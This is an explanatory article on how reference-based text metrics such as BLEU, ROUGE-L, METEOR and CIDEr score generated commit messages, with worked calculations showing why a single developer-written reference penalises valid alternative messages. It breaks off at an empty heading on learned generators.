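# Why reference-based text metrics mislead when many outputs are valid: the case of commit message generation

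## What is a reference-based metric, and how did commit messages come to be scored with one?

A reference-based metric is a formula or trained model that scores a machine-written text by its similarity to one that a person wrote for the same input. Researchers use such metrics for machine translation, summarisation, dialogue, image captioning and other language generation tasks. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. A computer can apply these metrics to thousands of outputs, and research groups can use the scores to compare their systems.

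The method works less well where many different texts would be equally correct. Two translators of the same sentence have to convey the same content, but two people summarising the same article may pick different points and both do it well. Similarity to one of those summaries then measures agreement with its author's choices as well as quality. This problem is clear in commit message generation, the automatic writing of the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, where software engineering researchers have studied it for years.

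### Commits, diffs and what readers want from a message

Programmers keep the history of a project in a version control system such as Git. Each stored change is called a commit, and the programmer stores a short text with it, called the commit message. Git can also compute the diff, the list of lines the change added and removed.

*On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from a Java graphics library. The method `setIndices` copies an array of numbers into a buffer, and the commit adds one line, `this.indices.clear();`, to reset the buffer before copying. The developer's message was `[fixed] Bug in Mesh.setIndices(). had to clear buffer`, which names the changed method and hints at the reason for the change.

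For *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), Tian, Zhang and colleagues read 46 academic studies, went through the top 50 web results for "good commit message", and asked 30 experienced open-source developers for their views. About 93% of the developers thought a message should summarise what changed and explain why the change was needed. Researchers now call these two kinds of content What and Why. They matter most in long-lived projects, where the message may be the only explanation left once the original developers have gone.

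Tian and colleagues applied the rule flexibly. They accepted "fix typo a->an" although it gives no reason, because any reader can supply one. They also counted a link to a bug report as a Why. So even under a two-part definition, whether a message is good depends partly on what its reader can work out alone.

A program could find the What in the diff, at least in raw form, but the Why is often nowhere in the code. As Tian and colleagues put it, the intent exists only in the developer's mind until somebody writes it down.

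### References, candidates and the two levels of comparison

A commit message generator takes a diff and produces a message. To score that message automatically, researchers need something to compare it with, and the message the developer wrote is already in the repository. The developer's message becomes the reference, and the generated message is the candidate.

For the buffer commit, the neural model Ptr-Net produced the candidate `[fixed] Mesh.setVertices().` It has nine words and punctuation marks, eight of which also occur in the reference. The ninth, `setVertices`, is the wrong method. The name appears in the header line of the diff, which is probably where the model got it. A plain count of shared words would rate this candidate highly, although it would send a reader to the wrong place. BLEU would score it lower because it also accounts for longer word sequences and length, but it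 has no way to give the method name extra weight.

BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and chrF are overlap metrics, which count the words or characters that the candidate and reference share. Learned metrics such as BERTScore and COMET compare the two texts using a trained neural model, so different words with similar meanings can still match. Both kinds need a reference. In reference-free evaluation, a person or a large language model instead judges the candidate against the diff.

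Researchers can use any of these scores at two levels. At the segment level, they compare the scores of individual texts to judge whether one message is better than another. At the system level, they average each generator's scores over a whole test set and compare the averages. The two levels involve very different amounts of data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate translation metrics, uses data from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of an annual translation competition, in which each language pair has 12 to 26 competing systems but 557 to 1,976 segments. A metric can misjudge many individual texts and still rank systems correctly, provided its errors affect all the systems alike.

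Researchers usually check whether a metric agrees with people by computing a rank correlation between its scores and human ratings. Spearman's coefficient converts both sets of scores into ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's coefficient counts the pairs of items that the two sets of scores put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both coefficients range from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, with 0 indicating no relation.

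A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a metric is reliable when there are few items to rank. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, reports system-level Kendall correlations of 1.00 for most metrics, including BLEU, and 0.33 or −0.33 for nearly all the rest within each task. One would expect these values from only three systems. Three systems make three pairs, so one reversed pair gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Random guessing would put three systems in the right order one time in six.

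### How the diff became a source sentence

The first commit message generators, such as DeltaDoc and ChangeScribe, did not use references. They analysed the changed code and filled in templates according to fixed rules. Their output was often several lines long and gave a good description of what had changed, but did not explain why. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the evaluation methods of sixteen generators, and for the three rule-based ones it lists only human judgement.

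Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, instead treated the diff as a sentence in a foreign language and the commit message as its translation. They had noticed that commit messages are short and repetitive. In an earlier collection of two million messages, 82% had only one sentence, and 47% followed the pattern of a verb with its direct object ("adds support for..."). Such regular text seemed learnable, and every repository already held the kind of training data that translation researchers use, which is pairs of an input and a human-written output.

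They kept the first sentence of each message and dropped any pair whose diff ran past 100 words and symbols or whose message ran past 30. They then kept only messages that fit the verb-object pattern, which left about 32,000 commits, and set aside 3,000 of these for testing. They trained Nematus, an off-the-shelf neural translation program, with settings from a winning entry in a translation competition.

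BLEU was built into the translation software that Jiang and colleagues used to train their model. The software computed it at regular intervals to check the model's progress, and they used it again for the final test. They compared the model with MOSES, an older statistical program that also came from translation. The neural model scored 31.92 out of 100 and MOSES scored 3.63. Much of the gap has to do with length, because MOSES produced almost six times as many words as the references contained, and BLEU divides the number of matches by the number of words produced.

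The failure of MOSES also points to a weakness in the analogy with translation. A translation should keep everything in the source and is roughly the same length, whereas a commit message leaves out nearly everything in the diff, and its author has to choose what to keep. In that respect, writing a commit message is closer to summarisation.

Jiang and colleagues used human raters as well as BLEU, because BLEU's inventors had not recommended it for single sentences and because it compares wording, whereas people can compare meaning. They hired 20 people, 18 of them professional programmers, for half an hour each. The raters scored pairs of messages from 0 (no similarity) to 7 (identical in meaning). In one worked example from the instructions, the recommended score was 6 for "Added X to readme" and "edit readme", which share only the word "readme".

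Of the 983 generated messages scored, 248 got a 0 and 234 got a 7, while no score in between went to more than 100 messages. The model's messages were often either very good or useless, and nobody could have seen this from its BLEU score of 31.92 alone.

But the raters, too, were scoring closeness to the developer's message, so the human check shared the metric's main assumption. A rater who followed the instructions had to mark down a correct message if it made a different point from the original. According to Zeng and colleagues, later evaluations of the generators NNGen, ContextNMT and FIRA also asked developers to rate how similar the candidate was to the reference, on a five-point scale. Only more recent work, beginning with systems such as CoRec and RACE, has asked raters about qualities of the message itself, such as whether it is informative or useful.

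### What the metric saves, and what it assumes

Automatic scores are attractive because human rating is slow and expensive. In that first human study, ten hours of paid work yielded just under 2,000 judgements, which covered about a third of the test set for one version of one model. A formula can score the whole test set every time a researcher changes the model. It also returns the same number for the same texts, whereas a second research group cannot easily hire the same raters. Jiang and colleagues mention both reproducibility and comparison with other systems as reasons to use BLEU.

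Reference-based metrics assume that closeness to one human-written text indicates quality. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares this to the use of surrogate endpoints in clinical medicine, where a trial measures an AIDS drug's effect on the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. A surrogate is sound only if separate studies have shown that it predicts the outcome people care about.

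Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Using thresholds from the assessment of medical treatments, he called a correlation high from 0.85 and medium from 0.70. Most correlations were at least medium only when BLEU was used to rank whole translation systems. They were poor for single translated texts, and for systems that generate language from other inputs they were poor both for whole systems and for single texts. Even for whole translation systems, the correlation varied widely. Over ten years of the same translation competition, it ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German-to-English systems. Reiter concluded that BLEU suits its original purpose, quick checks during the development of translation systems, but should not be the main evidence that a new method works.

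Other surveys describe similar limits on where BLEU is useful. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work in which BLEU works well for translation but poorly for image captions and dialogue replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that BLEU was meant for translation with several references per sentence, and that on open-ended tasks with a single reference its scores are often near zero even for very good outputs. The guide recommends BLEU only where several diverse references are available and good outputs vary little.

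Commit message generation meets neither condition. A repository normally holds one message per commit, so there is only one reference. The diff constrains the content more than a line of dialogue constrains the reply, and a message that describes the wrong method is incorrect. But the author still decides which part of the change to mention and how much of the reason to give, and the reason may not be in the diff. BLEU may work for commit messages, but the evidence from translation doesn't show that it does, so the metric needs validation on this task.

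### Current practice

BLEU became standard anyway. Zeng and colleagues list thirteen generators that are not rule-based, and all of them were scored with BLEU. Eight were also scored with METEOR, seven with ROUGE and one with CIDEr, an image-captioning metric that gives more weight to distinctive words. Eight of the thirteen also had human evaluation. For the other five, the only evidence of quality is similarity to the developer's message.

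The practice has outlasted the translation models that introduced it. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether large language models write better messages when they also receive the bug report or feature request behind a change. It scored the messages with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, CIDEr and a similarity measure based on Sentence-BERT, a neural model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same five metrics for a system that gives the model related code from the rest of the project. The two papers share four authors, so they reflect one group's habit more than they provide independent evidence of what the field does.

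Both papers add human ratings of qualities such as completeness and clarity instead of similarity, but for far fewer commits than they scored automatically. Ren and colleagues computed the automatic metrics on 1,061 commits and had two people rate messages for 50. Xiong and colleagues used 7,522 commits for their main automatic comparison and had three people rate messages for 50. Cost still limits how much of the evidence comes from people. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that the two kinds of evaluation did not always agree, and they describe the metrics as approximate proxies for quality.

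The scores have become hard to interpret. The 2017 model, which trained for 38 hours on a single consumer graphics card, reached a BLEU of 31.92. GPT-5.5 reached 24.52 in the best configuration that Ren and colleagues tried, and stayed below 16 when given only the diff. The studies used different test sets and calculated BLEU differently, so the comparison does not show that the older model wrote better messages.

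## How do BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR turn two texts into a score?

All overlap metrics split the two texts into tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), count the tokens or runs of tokens that the texts share, and divide by the length of one text or of both. They differ in what counts as a match, which length they divide by, and how much word order matters. Even two research groups that both report a BLEU score for their commit messages may have calculated it with different formulas.

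Suppose a commit deletes some code that the program can never reach, and the developer describes it as "Remove dead code ." The spaces separate the tokens, so the message has four, including the full stop. Three generators produce these candidates:

- "Remove unused code ."
- "Remove dead link ."
- "Delete unreachable branch ."

"Remove unused code ." and "Delete unreachable branch ." both describe the change correctly. "Remove dead link ." describes some other change, perhaps to a web page.

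### BLEU step by step

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The reference contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams ("Remove dead", "dead code" and "code ."), two 3-grams and one 4-gram. For each length from one to four, BLEU computes the n-gram precision, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Plain precision can reward nonsense. The candidate "code code code code" would score 4 out of 4 on single tokens, because "code" occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Since the reference contains "code" once, the precision drops to 1/4.

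With several references, the cap is the largest number of times the n-gram occurs in any one of them, and different n-grams can match different references. If "Delete unused code ." were a second reference, all four tokens of "Remove unused code ." would match, with "Remove" found in one reference and "unused" in the other.

A candidate that leaves out most of the content can still have perfect precision. The obvious remedy is recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. As Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, explain, BLEU does without recall because it is unclear what recall means when a candidate faces several references at once. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead, which lowers the score of any candidate shorter than the reference. With c for the candidate's length and r for the reference's, the whole formula is:

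```
p_n  = clipped n-gram matches / n-grams in the candidate
BP   = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 - r/c)
BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)
```

Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100. A candidate half as long as the reference has a brevity penalty of e^(−1), which cuts its score to about 37% of what it would otherwise be.

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero whenever any precision is zero. None of the three example candidates shares a 3-gram or 4-gram with "Remove dead code .", so all three score 0, including the two correct ones. The documentation for the *BLEU Score* module in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, includes a warning about this and an example sentence with no shared 3-grams or 4-grams. The sentence scores 0.0 under the plain formula and 0.037 with one of NLTK's smoothing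 functions, which replace zero counts with small positive numbers.

Zeros are rarely a problem on whole test sets, for which Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU, because the calculation adds up the matches and the n-gram totals over all the sentences before dividing. If a test set has four commits that all have the reference "Remove dead code .", and the outputs are the three candidates above plus one exact copy, the pooled precisions are 11/16, 5/12, 2/8 and 1/4, which give a BLEU of 36.6. Scoring the four messages separately and averaging gives 25.0, from three zeros and one 100. Both calculations are valid, but the first measures n-gram overlap across the whole test set and the second measures the average score per message. If a paper reports only "BLEU", readers can't tell which one it used.

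### The three BLEU variants in commit message papers

Tao and colleagues found and named three versions of BLEU in the commit message literature. One of these, B-Moses, is the formula above without smoothing. It is named after the Moses translation software, whose script Jiang and colleagues used to compute their score of 31.92. The later generators NNGen and PtrGNCMsg were scored with the same script.

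B-Norm makes two changes. It converts both texts to lower case, and for n-grams longer than one token it adds one to the top and the bottom of each precision. For the example, this works out as follows (the arrows show the effect of adding one):

| n-gram length | "Remove unused code ." | "Remove dead link ." | "Delete unreachable branch ." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 → 2/4 | 1/3 → 2/4 | 0/3 → 1/4 |
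| 3 | 0/2 → 1/3 | 0/2 → 1/3 | 0/2 → 1/3 |
| 4 | 0/1 → 1/2 | 0/1 → 1/2 | 0/1 → 1/2 |
| B-Norm | 50.0 | 50.0 | 31.9 |

The candidates are as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty doesn't apply. "Remove unused code ." and "Remove dead link ." each differ from the reference by one word. The first substitution preserves the meaning and the second changes it, but the formula doesn't measure that difference. "Delete unreachable branch ." is also correct, but it gets the lowest score.

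Even the 31.9 comes only from the full stop, the one token that "Delete unreachable branch ." shares with the reference. An unrelated message such as "Upgrade login page ." would also score 31.9. B-Norm does not smooth single-token matches, so without the full stops the correct message would score 0.

B-CC instead smooths each value by averaging the already smoothed value for the next shorter n-gram, the raw value for the current length and the raw value for the next longer one. It keeps capital letters. The evaluation of the CC2Vec model used B-CC through NLTK. The three example candidates score 22.8, 22.8 and 9.6, in the same order as with B-Norm but much lower.

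Tao and colleagues illustrate the differences with real pairs from their data:

| Reference | Candidate | B-Moses | B-Norm | B-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix merge conflicts | fix merge conflicts | 0 | 100 | 25.00 |
| add setup | add setUp | 0 | 100 | 22.80 |
| Fix typo | Fix typo in core - validation . adoc | 0 | 19.64 | 12.54 |
| Remove dead code . | [ GR - 19154 ] Remove unused code . | 0 | 19.07 | 13.25 |

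"fix merge conflicts" differs from its reference only in a capital letter, yet it scores 0, 100 and 25 under the three variants. Message length also affects the score: a three-token message contains no 4-gram, so even an exact copy would score 0 under B-Moses. Under B-CC an exact copy would score about 70, so the lower-case "f" lowers the score by about 45 points.

Short messages like this are common. In a dataset of commits in five programming languages built by Tao and colleagues, 17.19% of messages have fewer than five tokens. When a candidate is scored alone under B-Moses, it always gets 0 if the reference has three tokens or fewer. If the reference has four tokens, the candidate scores above 0 only if it contains the whole reference. Pooling over a test set removes the zeros, but the shortest messages then contribute nothing to the 4-gram count, so that part of the score depends on the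 longer messages.

Lower-casing can also hide real differences. B-Norm gives a perfect score to "add setUp" when the reference is "add setup", but Java is case-sensitive, so "setUp" and "setup" could be two different methods.

The candidate in the last row is "Remove unused code ." from the worked example with "[ GR - 19154 ]" added, a ticket number from the project's issue tracker. The ticket number's five tokens match nothing in the reference, and they lower the B-Norm score from 50.0 to 19.07. A developer who uses the issue tracker might well prefer the version with the number.

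BLEU penalises the model's message for the buffer commit in the previous section more for its brevity than for naming the wrong method. In the form that Tao and colleagues scored, the reference ends with "had to clear buffer first ." and has 17 tokens, while the candidate has nine. The candidate's smoothed precisions are 8/9, 6/9, 3/8 and 1/7, and their geometric mean is 42 on a 100-point scale. The brevity penalty cuts this to the published 18.97. If the model had correctly written `setIndices` instead of `setVertices`, the score would have been only 35.3, because no nine-token message can score above 45 against this reference.

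The paper's formulas are not quite enough to reproduce these published scores. The textbook brevity penalty gives 17.4 for the buffer commit under B-Norm. Getting the published 18.97 also requires adding one to both lengths, which the paper doesn't mention. The paper describes B-CC as averaging matched counts, but that would give "fix merge conflicts" 33.3. The published 25.00 comes from averaging the precisions.

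In another example, a 15-token candidate contains all six tokens of its reference. The published B-Moses score is 22.31, but the formula gives 32.4. Swapping the candidate and the reference gives 22.31. These errors are small, but they occur in a paper meant to sort out the variants, and other papers probably contain similar ones.

On whole test sets, the gaps between BLEU variants differ from one dataset to another. Tao and colleagues ran Jiang and colleagues' 2017 model on the dataset it was designed for and got 34.03 under B-Moses, 31.11 under B-Norm and 26.00 under B-CC. On the Java part of their own dataset, the same model got 6.29, 12.39 and 7.67. B-Moses gives the highest score in the first case and the lowest in the second, so there is no fixed way to convert a score from one variant to another. The choice of variant can also change which model scores higher.

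### ROUGE-L

The ROUGE metrics come from research on automatic summarisation. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and the simplest versions, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, give the share of the reference's 1-grams or 2-grams that appear in the candidate. Commit message papers mostly use ROUGE-L. Lin, in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the family, defines it through the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts. This is the longest list of tokens that occur in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m tokens and a candidate of n tokens:

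```
R = LCS / m
P = LCS / n
ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)
```

The number β sets the balance between recall R and precision P. At β = 1 they count equally, and as β grows the score approaches recall alone.

"Remove unused code ." and "Remove dead link ." each share three of the reference's four tokens, in the same order, so both get a ROUGE-L of 3/4, or 0.75. "Delete unreachable branch ." shares only the full stop and gets 0.25. The candidates and the reference are equally long, so recall equals precision and β doesn't affect the scores.

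The choice of β does affect the score of the candidate with the ticket number, which has nine tokens, three of them shared with the reference. Its recall is still 0.75, but its precision is only 3/9, so with β = 1 it scores 0.46. For the summarisation competitions of the time, Lin set β so high that only recall counted, and the candidate would then score 0.75. Two papers that both report ROUGE-L may therefore differ in whether extra words lower the score.

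ROUGE-L needs no smoothing, because a single shared token gives a score above zero, even in a message too short to contain a 4-gram. The score also depends on word order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which reverses the meaning, scores 0.5. Because ROUGE-L counts only one common subsequence, "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, even though it contains two correct fragments, "the gunman" and "police killed". With several references, ROUGE-L compares the candidate with each and keeps the highest score.

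### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to fix weaknesses of BLEU. They objected that BLEU ignores recall and that its geometric mean can make scores for single sentences meaningless. They also argued that longer n-grams are an indirect way of checking word order, which a metric could measure directly.

METEOR first pairs words in one text with words in the other, using each word at most once. It matches identical words, then remaining words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers". Finally, it matches synonyms using WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meaning. If several pairings match the same number of words, METEOR picks the one in which the fewest pairs cross.

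The pairs give a precision P and a recall R over single tokens, which METEOR combines with nine times as much weight on recall. It then groups the matched tokens into chunks, where a chunk is a run of matches that sit next to each other in the same order in both texts. Many small chunks indicate scrambled or interrupted wording and lead to a larger penalty:

```
Fmean   = 10 × P × R / (R + 9 × P)
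penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³
METEOR  = Fmean × (1 - penalty)
```

Banerjee and Lavie use the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" with the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, so P is 1 and R is 6/7. The missing "then" splits the matches into two chunks, and the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.02. The final score is 0.85.

If only identical words match, "Remove unused code ." and "Remove dead link ." tie again at 0.64, each with three matches in two chunks. "Delete unreachable branch ." scores 0.125.

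METEOR can match words by their stems, so it matches "Remove", "Removed" and "Removes", which developers use for the same action. BLEU and ROUGE-L, in their basic forms, do not. *Evaluating Commit Message Generation* (Dey, Vinayakarao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Update change" and "Updated changes", which share no exact word. METEOR matches both words by their stems and gives the pair 0.94, the same score as an exact copy of a two-word message.

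The synonym stage covers only some differences in wording. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version in which two words match at this stage only if WordNet lists them together in at least one synonym set. If "Delete" and "Remove" met that condition, "Delete unreachable branch ." would have two matches in two chunks, and its score under the 2005 formula would rise from 0.125 to 0.25, still far below the 0.64 of "Remove dead link ." The rest of the sentence is harder to match, because "branch" is not a synonym of "code" in ordinary English. The two phrases describe the same thing only because of what this commit did, which a dictionary does not cover. General dictionaries also lack entries for method names.

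Denkowski and Lavie add a fourth stage that matches whole phrases, using a table of paraphrases. They build the table from translation data, treating two English phrases as probable paraphrases if both translate the same foreign phrase. "Unreachable branch" and "dead code" would match if translators had used them for the same foreign expression often enough, which seems unlikely outside a collection of programming texts. For English, an identical word has a weight of 1, a synonym 0.8, and a stem or paraphrase match 0.6. Content words count for more than function words such as "the". The developers tuned all these weights so that the scores would agree with human rankings of translations.

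These stages all add credit for words that differ on the surface, but none subtracts credit for a wrong word. "Remove dead link ." therefore still gets credit for everything it shares with the reference.

METEOR's chunk penalty lowers the scores of very short messages even when they are exact copies. An exact copy always forms a single chunk, but the penalty grows as the number of matches falls, so a four-token copy scores 0.99 and a one-word copy, such as "Cleanup" for "Cleanup", scores only 0.5. To fix this, Dey and colleagues proposed Log-MNEXT, a version of METEOR for commit messages with no penalty for identical texts. It also converts both messages to lower case and removes punctuation before matching. The full stop in "Delete unreachable branch" then no longer counts as a match, and the message scores 0 unless the synonym or paraphrase stages find one. Dey and colleagues list more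 careful handling of capitals and punctuation as future work, which makes sense for messages that contain names like `Mesh.setIndices()`.

### CIDEr

BLEU and ROUGE-L give a full stop the same weight as the name of a method. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) weights each n-gram by how distinctive it is. It is designed to measure how close an image caption comes to what most people write about the image, which the paper distinguishes from which caption people like best.

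CIDEr first reduces all words to their stems. It then turns each sentence into a list of numbers, one for every n-gram:

```
weight = (n-gram's share of the sentence) × log(N / d)
```

N is the number of images in the dataset, and d is the number of images whose references contain the n-gram. For commit messages, commits take the place of images. An n-gram that appears in the references for every commit has a weight of log(1), which is zero. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the candidate's list and the reference's, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the sentences share no n-gram with a nonzero weight. It averages this over all the references, and then over n-gram lengths from one to four.

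This should help with messages like "Fix bug in Mesh.setIndices()", since "fix" and "bug" are common and the method name is rare. But CIDEr can also rank a wrong message above a correct one. In an invented test set of 1,000 commits, all the references contain a full stop, 50 contain "remove", 50 contain "code", 5 contain "dead", 10 contain "unused" and 10 contain "link". If the reference is "Remove dead code .", then on single words "Remove unused code ." scores 0.42 and "Remove dead link ." scores 0.72. This is because the rare word "dead" has most of the reference's weight, and the wrong message, "Remove dead link .", happens to contain it. The earlier metrics scored the two messages equally.

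Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 descriptions per image so that the average would reflect a consensus. With one reference per commit, there is no consensus to measure, and the score is only a weighted comparison with one developer's wording.

Many evaluations use a modified version, CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues found that the basic formula can give high scores to long sentences that repeat a few heavily weighted words, so CIDEr-D clips the counts, as BLEU does. It also lowers the score as the difference in length between the two texts grows, whichever is longer. A difference of five tokens multiplies the score by 0.71. CIDEr-D does not use stems, so "Removed" no longer matches "Remove". It also multiplies the result by 10, so a paper's CIDEr and BLEU figures can be on different scales even before conversion to percentages.

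### Edit distance and chrF

Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the candidate into the reference. Dey and colleagues examined a version called translation edit rate (TER), which they define as the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the reference. Lower is better. "Remove unused code ." and "Remove dead link ." each need one substitution and score 0.25, while "Delete unreachable branch ." needs three and scores 0.75. TER has no upper limit, because a long candidate can need more edits than the reference has words. The candidate with the ticket number needs five deletions and a substitution, so it scores 6/4, or 1.5.

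The chrF metric applies the same ideas to characters. It counts the character sequences that the two texts share, usually up to six characters long, and combines precision and recall into one score with more weight on recall. It needs no stemmer, since "Removed" and "Remove" share most of their characters. For the same reason, it gives partial credit for a wrong name that resembles the right one, and similar names are common in code. Of the nine three-character sequences in `setVertices`, three also occur in `setIndices` ("set", "ice" and "ces"). The wrong method in the buffer commit would therefore lower the score less under chrF than under a metric that compares whole words.

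## What goes wrong when one code change has many valid messages?

A commit's valid set is all the messages that a competent reader would accept as correct for it. For almost any commit, this set contains several messages. The reference is usually one of them, the message the developer happened to write. A candidate can also be valid but share few words with the reference.

*Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the output of Jiang and colleagues' 2017 model. A developer added the line `import h2o_hosts` to a Python test file and wrote the message "missing import". The model produced "Add h2o_hosts". Two raters scored the pair 6 or 7 on the 0-to-7 scale for similarity in meaning that Jiang and colleagues used. The messages have no words in common, so BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR all give the generated message a score of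 0.

The training data contained a very similar change to another test file, with the message "add h2o_hosts". If the developer of the test commit had written that message, the same model output for the same code change would have scored 100 under B-Norm, the BLEU variant that ignores capital letters.

### How two correct messages can differ

Messages in a valid set can differ in wording, in level of detail and in choice of content.

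The simplest way valid messages differ is in wording. Another commit in the same 2018 paper restricts Findbugs, a bug-finding tool, to a project's main source code. The developer wrote "run Findbugs on main only", and a generator that copies messages from similar past commits produced "Only run findbugs for main". Ignoring capitals, the two messages share four of their five words, in a different order. The generated message scores about 40 under B-Norm and 0.6 under ROUGE-L with lower-casing.

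Level of detail can matter more than wording. If the reference and the candidate are both "Remove dead code ." METEOR gives 0.99. Suppose the developer had written "Remove dead code . The branch became unreachable when the login check moved to the server ." The candidate is still correct, but it matches only four of the reference's 17 tokens. Its METEOR score falls to 0.25 because METEOR puts most of its weight on recall, and the brevity penalty cuts its BLEU score from 100 to about 4. Extra detail in the candidate also lowers its score, as with the ticket number in the previous section.

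Differences in content are the hardest for a metric to handle. A message can describe what the software now does, which code objects changed, or why the change was needed. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the developer wrote "Added hash_create option so hashes can create new threads", and the model generated "Add hash_create parameter to add_comment and update process_hashes call". The developer described a new feature for users, while the model listed the parts of the code that changed. The messages share only `hash_create`, plus "Add" and "Added" if the metric compares stems. With both matches, and each underscored name counted as one word, the 2005 METEOR formula gives about 0.21.

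Developers who explain the reason for a change also have several ways to do it. Tian and colleagues sorted 252 well-written messages by how they expressed the Why. The most common way, describing how and where an error occurs, appeared in only 50 messages, or about 20%. Another 24 explained that something was out of date, 15 appealed to a convention or standard, and 13 named an improvement the change was meant to bring. These messages come from different commits, so the counts don't show that every commit allows every kind of reason, but many commits allow more than one. For example, the message for a bug fix can describe the bug's symptoms or how the fix resolves it, and the sample contains both.

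### Why METEOR gives good messages low scores

Zeng and colleagues also examined how often such differences lead to low scores. They sampled 400 commits from Python and Java projects and had three language models of different sizes each write a third of the messages. Early ratings were mostly high, so they told the models to write poor messages for a fifth of the commits. Six experienced developers then rated the messages from 0 to 4 on What and on Why, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

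Zeng and colleagues then compared the What ratings with METEOR, which had agreed with the raters more closely than any other reference-based metric they tested. They found 101 messages with a human rating in the top 30% and a METEOR score in the bottom 30%. Only one message had a high METEOR score and a low human rating.

The 101-to-1 split is weak evidence of how often METEOR gets the order of two messages wrong. If "top 30%" referred to ranks, each group would contain about 120 of the 400 messages, and METEOR would have put most of the raters' favourites near the bottom, which would contradict the positive correlation of 0.42 that the same paper reports. The cut-offs probably refer to the scoring scales, for example a rating above 2.8 out of 4 and a METEOR score below 0.3. Since most of the messages were good and METEOR scores for commit messages tend to be low, many messages would meet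 both conditions even if the metric ranked them fairly well.

The causes of the low scores are more informative. Zeng and colleagues read the messages and sorted them into four groups, which add up to more than 101 because some messages belong to several:

| Cause of the low METEOR score | Messages |
|---|---|
| The candidate and the reference make different valid points | 45 |
| The reference is vague or incomplete | 32 |
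| The two express the same content in different words or style | 22 |
| The reference is very detailed | 11 |

The `hash_create` commit belongs to the largest group. In an example of different wording, the developer wrote "[Tiny]Remove duplicated assignment" and the model wrote "Remove redundant GcsClient instantiation". The messages share only the word "Remove", and their METEOR score under the 2005 formula is about 0.1. They also differ in content, since only the model's message names the class involved.

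In the 32 cases with vague or incomplete references, the developer's own message is the problem, whereas in the other groups both messages can be good. Raters liked the very detailed references most because they contain the Why as well as the What. A candidate that describes the change correctly but omits those details has low recall.

The sorting depends on the researchers' judgement and covers only one metric and the What ratings, but it gives a rough idea of how much matching synonyms and paraphrases could help. Such matching could help with the 22 cases of different wording. It can't do much for the 45 cases in which the two messages make different points, because even a perfect comparison of meaning would find that those messages differ.

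### What a single reference rewards

These low scores might look like bad luck, spread evenly over all generators. But some ways of writing are luckier than others. Suppose that developers, given the same commit, would write various messages with various probabilities, and that the reference is one random draw from these. The average score that a candidate c can expect is then:

```
expected score of c = sum over all messages r of
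                      P(reference is r) × similarity(c, r)
```

The simplest similarity measure is exact matching, which gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. The expected score of a candidate message c is then the probability that the developer wrote c. The candidate with the highest expected score is therefore the message the developer was most likely to write, however good the alternatives are.

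In an example with invented numbers, 60% of developers would name the changed code in their message for each commit in a test set, 25% would describe the new behaviour and 15% would give the reason. All three messages are valid, and developers who make the same choice write identical text.

| What the generator writes | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always names the changed code | 0.60 |
| Always describes the new behaviour | 0.25 |
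| Always gives the reason | 0.15 |
| Varies in the same proportions as developers | 0.445 |

The last figure is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.15. All four generators write only valid messages, yet their scores range from 0.15 to 0.60. The generator that writes exactly as developers do scores about a quarter less than the one that always names the changed code. No mixture can score above 0.60, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores in the first three rows.

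Real metrics give partial credit for similar texts, so the best candidate is the one closest on average to all the likely references, which may be a message that no developer would write. Suppose that a third of developers would write "Remove dead code .", a third "Remove unused code ." and a third "Remove unreachable code ." Under ROUGE-L, each of these scores 1 when it matches the reference and 0.75 otherwise, for an average of 0.83. The vaguer "Remove code ." scores 0.86 against each of the three, if recall and precision count equally. It scores higher because it leaves out the word on which developers differ, but that word also explains why the removal was safe.

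Many projects have conventions for commit messages, and it is useful for a generator to learn them. But the score combines typical wording with accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether a generator scored well because it described the change accurately or because it used the wording most developers use.

### What learned generators write

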